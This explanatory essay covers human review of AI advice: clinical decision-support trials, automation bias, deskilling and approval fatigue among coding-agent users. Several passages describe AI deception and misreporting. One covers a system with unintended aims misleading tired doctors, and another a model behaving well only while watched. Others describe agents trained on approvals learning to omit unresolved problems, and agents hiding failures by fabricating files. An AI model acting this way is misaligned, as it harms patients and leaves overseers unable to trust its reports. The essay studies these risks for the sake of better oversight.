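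When people's advantage over an AI comes from private information, it is harder to remove by training the AI. A physician may notice that a patient looks frightened or smells of alcohol, and a manager may know that a supplier is about to close. The AI could use these facts too if someone entered them, so the advantage lasts only as long as recording them is too slow, expensive or intrusive. People's knowledge of their own preferences is also hard to replace by training, since no answer key can show that an AI chose better between a faster vaccine and a cheaper one. The three scores are useful for the factual judgments behind such a choice, including how soon each vaccine would be ready, but they can't settle who should make the choice.

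## What clinical decision support has shown

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or advice about a patient while they decide. Researchers have tested it for decades, sometimes on very large numbers of patients. In *Primary care in Kenya*, Korom and Kiptinness say it has to meet the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a clinician with a computer must get better results for the patient than the clinician alone. This is easier than outperforming both the clinician alone and the computer alone, but many systems have still struggled to do it.

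### Alerts before language models

The older systems mostly followed rules that people had written. For example, a reminder would appear on the physician's screen if a patient with diabetes was overdue for an eye examination. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) combined 108 studies of such systems in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. But in the trials that also measured whether patients reached clinical targets, such as controlled blood pressure, the median improvement was only 0.3 percentage points. An earlier review of 55 trials, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found a similar gap. Care improved in 52% of the trials that measured it, while patients' health improved in 31% of those that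 measured health.

Clinicians also dismiss many alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study. They were often right to, because the software warned about interactions that were trivial or that they already knew about. But a clinician who dismisses dozens of useless warnings a day may well dismiss an important one too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

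Software that learns from patient records can produce poor alerts too. Epic, whose records system many US hospitals use, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Chance would be 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only about one alert in eight was correct, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Careful human review can't make up for the failures of a system like this, because most of the patients it misses never trigger an alert.

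How much decision support helps also depends on how good care is without it. Korom and Kiptinness, who work for Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, argue that specialists in rich countries leave little room for improvement, while clinicians in Kenya treat a very wide range of conditions with less training. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to national guidelines at Penda rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year of installing a rule-based system. Penda made other improvements at the same time, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the software. The system covered only common conditions, so Penda later turned to language models.

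### Doctors with a chatbot on written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 50 US physicians in late 2023. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model since superseded.

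In the trial, doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On these figures, a hospital would have done better to use GPT-4 alone, which is why critics of human review often cite the trial.

The comparison was not quite even, however, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians received no training in using it. GPT-4's score also came from only 18 answers, three for each case, so its lead over the unaided physicians could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. And clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts for the written cases. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for letting a model diagnose patients without a physician's oversight.

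Several of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for physicians and AI to work together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 physicians using the same cases and scoring. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticize each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and could then revise.

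| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, standard GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% |

The AI-alone scores were fairly similar in the two trials, so Everett and colleagues attribute the physicians' improvement to the design rather than to a better model. They are probably mostly right, but these physicians also had more experience with AI, and those who answered before seeing the AI's advice got a second look at each case, which might have helped even without the advice.

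The trial therefore undermines the idea that adding a doctor must lower performance by 16 points. It does not show complementarity, because neither group did better than the AI working alone. The trial had only 30 AI answers for comparison, too few to tell whether the pairs were slightly worse than the AI or equally good.

Everett and colleagues found that a physician's diagnoses can influence an AI asked for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 3% of the time when the AI answered first, but 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them. A physician might find such agreement reassuring when in fact the AI was partly repeating the physician's own answers. The obvious fix is to have the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

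Advice also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. That is a net benefit if the errors corrected and the errors introduced were equally serious, which the scores don't measure.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested the effect of deliberately bad advice. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked on six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, another superseded OpenAI model. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group got the model's ordinary advice, and the other got advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

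The group with flawed advice scored 73% and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Participants didn't have to use the advice, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

This is strong evidence that a short course doesn't make physicians reliable at catching an AI's mistakes. It is weaker evidence against using AI. *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarizes an argument by the researchers Adam Rodman and Laura Zwaan that a biased model can still be useful, and that the important question is whether a clinician reasons better with it than alone. Qazi and colleagues' trial can't answer that question because no group worked without AI. Half of the cases also contained a planted error, so a model that made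 serious errors in 5% of cases would do far less harm on average.

Explaining the AI's advice is not a reliable remedy. A review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, including when the AI is wrong.

A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received advice from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three models from other families rated the advice for that case. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice. But the traffic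 light helps only when the other models detect the error, and models often make the same mistakes. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes on its own.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Studies in working clinics are more informative than studies of written cases because real patients can get better or worse. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a one-year internship. They see patients ranging from infants with fevers to adults with high blood pressure, often without a specialist to consult.

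Penda's first language-model assistant ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the notes in the background. A green tick meant it had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked optional advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could still leave the decision unchanged.

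Getting this to work took a lot of adjustment. When AI Consult ran only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, its advice came too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan already and found it awkward to change. When it raised red alerts for every missing detail of a patient's history, clinicians got more alerts than they could act on. Penda eventually ran the check each time a clinician finished a section of the notes, and reserved red alerts for the more serious problems.

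In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at its 15 Nairobi clinics. Korom and colleagues' study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 outside physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those percentages imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, a large improvement that still leaves many errors.

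However, physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also judged care from the notes, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could have scored better without treating anyone differently. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

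A more rigorous trial of the tool followed at Penda's clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases.

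| | Korom and colleagues' study | Agweyu and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Help with using the tool | Coaching and feedback after the first month | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Quality of recorded care | 13% fewer treatment errors | 71% higher odds of a better-rated treatment plan |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
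| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The "23% decrease" reported in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* is this adjusted figure. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

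The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none. Two other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. It began four days after Korom and colleagues' study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before. The earlier study had found that clinicians learned from the tool, as the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Penda also had regular audits and peer review, so the tool might do more good in clinics with weaker checks. The tool cost 4 cents a patient, so even a small benefit could be worthwhile.

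The clinicians' responses to red alerts are more revealing about human oversight. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Some clinicians may have been short of time or known something not in the notes, but the panel clearly thought that clinicians had neglected a lot of good advice.

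Coaching can lead clinicians to resolve more alerts. At the start of Korom and colleagues' study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached people individually and showed them how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%.

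That was sensible when the alerts were mostly right. But ranking clinicians by how many alerts they resolve rewards them for following the AI's advice even when it is wrong. A safer ranking would also credit them for rejecting bad advice, which would require experts to review a sample of the rejected alerts.

Neither study tested the AI alone, so they can't show whether it would have done better without the clinicians. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, gave NPR an example of what a clinician can add. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. The software showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The software flagged what she had overlooked, but she had to examine the child.

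### Dividing the work in radiology

The best results for AI assistance in live care come from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI chose whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women.

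The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between scheduled screenings and some of which the earlier screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is about 11 fewer cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that the rate would not rise by more than 20% with AI support, and it succeeded because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% rise.

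Screening in the trial caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* also reports the trial's earlier finding that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist not involved in the trial, cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that it covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

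MASAI combined augmentation with limited delegation. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI decided whether a second radiologist would read it too. This saved work by removing the second reader where the risk looked low, whereas adding AI advice to every human decision usually gives people more to read. The trial is good evidence for dividing the work carefully, but it can't establish whether the remaining radiologist was necessary, because no group's mammograms were read by AI alone.

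*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

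### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone would probably soon provide better care than doctors using AI. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is about cognitive work rather than surgery or other physical procedures.

They first claim that AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes much of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 16% for 20 physicians who reviewed most of the same cases. A Microsoft system diagnosed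 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, at lower cost, although the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 trial with real patients, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under standard care took more than 56.

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that the gap between AI and doctors will grow, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than a physician, having the physician correct it tends to make care worse. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, Goh and colleagues' trial, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

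They put part of the blame on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. This aversion appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, and that health systems should start working out how to regulate it, pay for it and assign liability.

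Two of the four authors could profit if this happens. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to look closely at which studies they accepted, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They still relied on Goh and colleagues, who used GPT-4.

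A reasonable defense of this is that if an old model already beat doctors, a newer one probably will too, whereas a tie with an old model is weak evidence about a newer one. The defense works less well for the claim about teams, because Everett and colleagues closed most of the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone without a better model, by changing how the doctors and the AI worked together.

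### Replies from doctors and researchers

Most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from written cases or actors playing patients, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that doing well on measurable steps, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, often fails to make patients healthier. He points to the Kenyan trial, in which treatment plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. The older reminder systems showed much the same pattern.

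This is a good objection to replacing doctors on the strength of simulated cases. But the Kenyan trial tested clinicians working with AI, the arrangement most doctors' organizations prefer, so its results are no more encouraging for augmentation. Emanuel and his co-authors could also point out that the clinicians ignored a lot of sound advice. A proper test of their claim would compare the health of similar patients treated by AI alone, doctors alone, and doctors with AI. None of the live studies described here did this, partly because current rules on liability and payment make it hard to include an AI-alone group.

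Another reply is that doctors have information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that patient histories helped radiologists, and Njeri could use a stethoscope. Goh and colleagues also note that good decisions depend on knowing the clinical setting, which their written cases left out. This advantage is real, but some of it would disappear if a nurse examined the patient and entered the findings, or if the AI could read the full record. It is a better argument for having someone with the patient than for giving a physician the final say.

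Unlike in the five tasks, AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in radiology. Emanuel and his co-authors accept this and exempt radiology from their rule. The rule therefore applies only where AI is clearly better, and radiology will stay exempt only until that is true there. A hospital should apply the rule to a task only after testing its own doctors and software on that task.

The American Medical Association rejects the idea that medicine is a collection of tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine, and says that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The association has its members' jobs to protect, but patients may well value a human doctor for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They might feel differently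 if they knew that the doctor made more mistakes. Trials can measure how much accuracy patients would give up by insisting on a doctor, and patients could then decide whether it was worth it.

### From honest errors to unintended aims

These trials deal almost entirely with accidental errors. GPT-4o might overlook an infection, but it did not choose to do so when a patient's doctor was too tired to notice. A system with unintended aims might do that, so the evidence applies only partly to such a system.

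The findings about people probably carry over best. Physicians who accept a planted error in a diagnosis might also accept a harmful step in a plan, and coaching clinicians to clear alerts would make them easier to mislead. Qazi and colleagues' trial comes closest to the dangerous case because the researchers chose the errors deliberately. But they did not tailor the errors to each physician or learn from the ones that failed. A capable system that did both could cause a drop larger than 14 points.

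When advice is nearly always sound, as it was in Kenya, algorithm aversion makes care worse because clinicians resist good advice. If a system were trying to mislead them, that resistance would offer some protection, and automation bias would be more dangerous than it is now. A hospital that trained its staff to trust an accurate system would give up some of that protection.

The safety records carry over least well. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients they analyzed in the AI group. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, a standard approximation gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

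upper limit, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ *n* = 3 ÷ 4,693 ≈ 1 in 1,600

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so serious harm at that rate would follow around 250 of them. The trial can't rule out that much harm even from honest errors, and Agweyu and colleagues say it was too small to detect rare harms. A larger trial would lower the limit for honest errors, but a system that behaved well only while researchers were watching could pass a trial of any size.

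In a closer test, researchers would let a model choose which errors to plant and reward it whenever physicians missed them. They could then measure how many of those errors physicians still caught, and whether the traffic light from other models still helped.

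## Keeping human reviewers able to catch errors

A person can keep the formal power to stop a machine but lose the ability to tell when to stop it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft, and much of its account also applies to people who review AI's work.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge wrote that engineers automated whatever they could because they considered human operators unreliable. This left operators with the tasks engineers did not know how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

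Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years only watching screens may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something unusual has already gone wrong. The operators of 1983 had learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would not.

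An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. People who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't get that time to prepare.

Watching for rare faults is hard too. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

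Bainbridge's most serious objection was that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer uses more information and works faster, the operator can't check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Monitoring is less of a problem when answers are easy to check, such as the solution to a Rubik's Cube.

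### Five ways that review fails

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong suggestions, as the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial often did. With anchoring, which is less obvious, a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may adjust it too little. An insurance assessor who would have priced a repair at $9,000 might see an AI estimate of $5,000, settle on $6,500 and regard that as an independent judgment.

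Reviewers lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what it means, when they stop taking part in the work. A developer who has approved 40 edits by a coding agent may not know which parts of the program have changed. Approval fatigue sets in when reviewers face a steady stream of requests that are nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Deskilling, the loss of skill at a task because a machine now does it or helps with it, takes longer. A reviewer who can no longer do the task will also find it harder to tell when the AI has done it badly.

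An approval rate, like the agreement rate that Nolla reports, can't reveal any of these problems. Other records are more useful, though each warning sign in them can have an innocent explanation.

| Problem | Sign in the records | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Reviewers approve errors that similar people catch without AI | The two groups saw cases of different difficulty |
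| Anchoring | Judgments are closer to the AI's answer when reviewers see it first | The AI's answer gave them useful information |
| Lost awareness | Reviewers step in late, or can't say what the agent is doing | The display hides what they need |
| Approval fatigue | Reviews get shorter during a session while approvals stay high | Reviewers get faster with practice |
| Deskilling | Accuracy without AI falls over months | Cases got harder or the workload rose |

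In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend tracking several of these signs, including review times that don't rise when an agent's work gets more complicated. They also warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to rate staff. Reviewers who know someone is timing them can leave a page open for longer, so measuring how many errors they catch is safer.

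### Developers who supervise coding agents

Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents as part of their daily work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although agents sometimes write code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on the same interviews, report that developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Even experienced developers relied on agents too much when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

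Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had at least seven years' programming experience, so less skilled users may well do worse. The interviews can't measure how many errors the developers' shortcuts let through.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked 1,053 paid testers for permission before it ran commands. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that replaces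 most of the requests, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because developers who use auto mode get more work out of its agent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

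Still, Anthropic's data on real users are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% of users have either bypassed the requests or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some may just have changed their minds, but users evidently read plans more carefully than individual commands.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

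The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centers then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

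Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was more than without it but no better than before it was introduced. If the effect is real, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI may overstate the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working unaided.

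Because this was an observational study, something else could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the three months after introducing the AI, up from 795 in the three months before. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for this extra workload, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, which could be chance. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

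Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues have since said their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than give a definitive answer.

Later research has not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

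| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds fell by 31% after adjustment. The Norwegian trial is good evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

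Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But continued AI use can't be the whole explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

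The evidence that AI makes clinicians lose skills is thin. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. But even a temporary effect would matter for oversight, because reviewers have to catch the AI's errors while people are using it.

### How poor review could enter training

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The same person has to use an agent, approve its steps and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People cope by doing less of the thinking themselves, so they get less practice at the thinking that oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues blame product design as well as human nature, since developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and the amount of work they finish.

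Poor review could also make the AI itself worse. Suppose an agent finishes most of a task and could report it in two ways. One report lists three unresolved problems and takes ten minutes to read. The other is short and confident and leaves the problems out. An alert reviewer would send the short report back, but a tired one might approve it and put off reading the long one. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the model on them, the model will learn to write reports like the short one, even if nobody intends it to. Later reviewers will then find problems harder to notice, and their approvals will be even less reliable.

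Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. Nobody has measured it from start to finish, but there is evidence for parts of it. People prefer models that agree with them, and Bengio and colleagues described an experiment in which feedback made a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Other researchers have found agents that hide failures, for example by making up a file they couldn't find. An agent that learned which parts of a report reviewers skip could put its failures there. Before training on approvals, developers can weaken the loop by checking them against independent evidence of how carefully people reviewed the work.

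One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents act, while search engines only return documents for a person to judge, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connections between regions when people wrote essays with a chatbot. Those recordings are poor evidence about reviewing, because people who do less of the writing presumably show less of the brain activity involved in it. The later colonoscopy studies somewhat support the idea that people adapt.

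They are more convincing when they argue that better explanations and activity logs won't solve the problem alone. They agree that such tools are necessary, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display can make up for reviewers working shifts that are too long.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who think oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned. They argue that this view relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human approval can't replace reviewers if the approval comes from careless reviewers. This is a strong argument against relying on human ratings, but it applies less to designs such as Bengio's Scientist AI, which would never be rewarded for pleasing anyone.

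### Changing how people review

Most of the evidence for possible remedies comes from settings other than the supervision of AI agents. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This prevents anchoring on the AI's answer and leaves a record of how often the AI changed someone's mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which making people think before they accepted advice reduced overreliance, although people may like such systems less. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's analysis first. Judging each case twice also takes time. Bainbridge described a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. It makes sense to reserve this method for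 important decisions and a random sample of ordinary ones.

A forced pause can be a delay before each approval or a break from reviewing. A delay is more likely to help if reviewers have to answer a question, such as what evidence would change their decision, than if they just wait. Research on vigilance supports regular breaks. However, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers.

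Rotating reviewers between tasks also limits fatigue. The evidence is indirect and includes research on boredom among people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. But each new reviewer has to work out what the agent is doing. If that takes 15 minutes and the reviewer can then pay good attention for 30, reviewers spend a third of their time catching up. Rotation therefore suits short, separate cases better than one agent's day-long project.

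Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practicing on a simulator. In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They don't think every lost skill is a problem, since a doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into examining hidden parts of the bowel. The loss becomes dangerous when nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads.

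It is unclear how much practice is enough. After they began using the AI, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If the AI caused the decline, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Practice might work better with quick feedback on what the person missed. Bainbridge considered quick feedback essential for learning to control an industrial plant.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

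Airport security software can insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice them. Companies can test the people who review an AI agent's work in a similar way, by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches few of them may need a break or more training.

Small tests give imprecise results. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number planted and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of plausible true rates:

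range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

= (0.638 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077

≈ 46% to 72%

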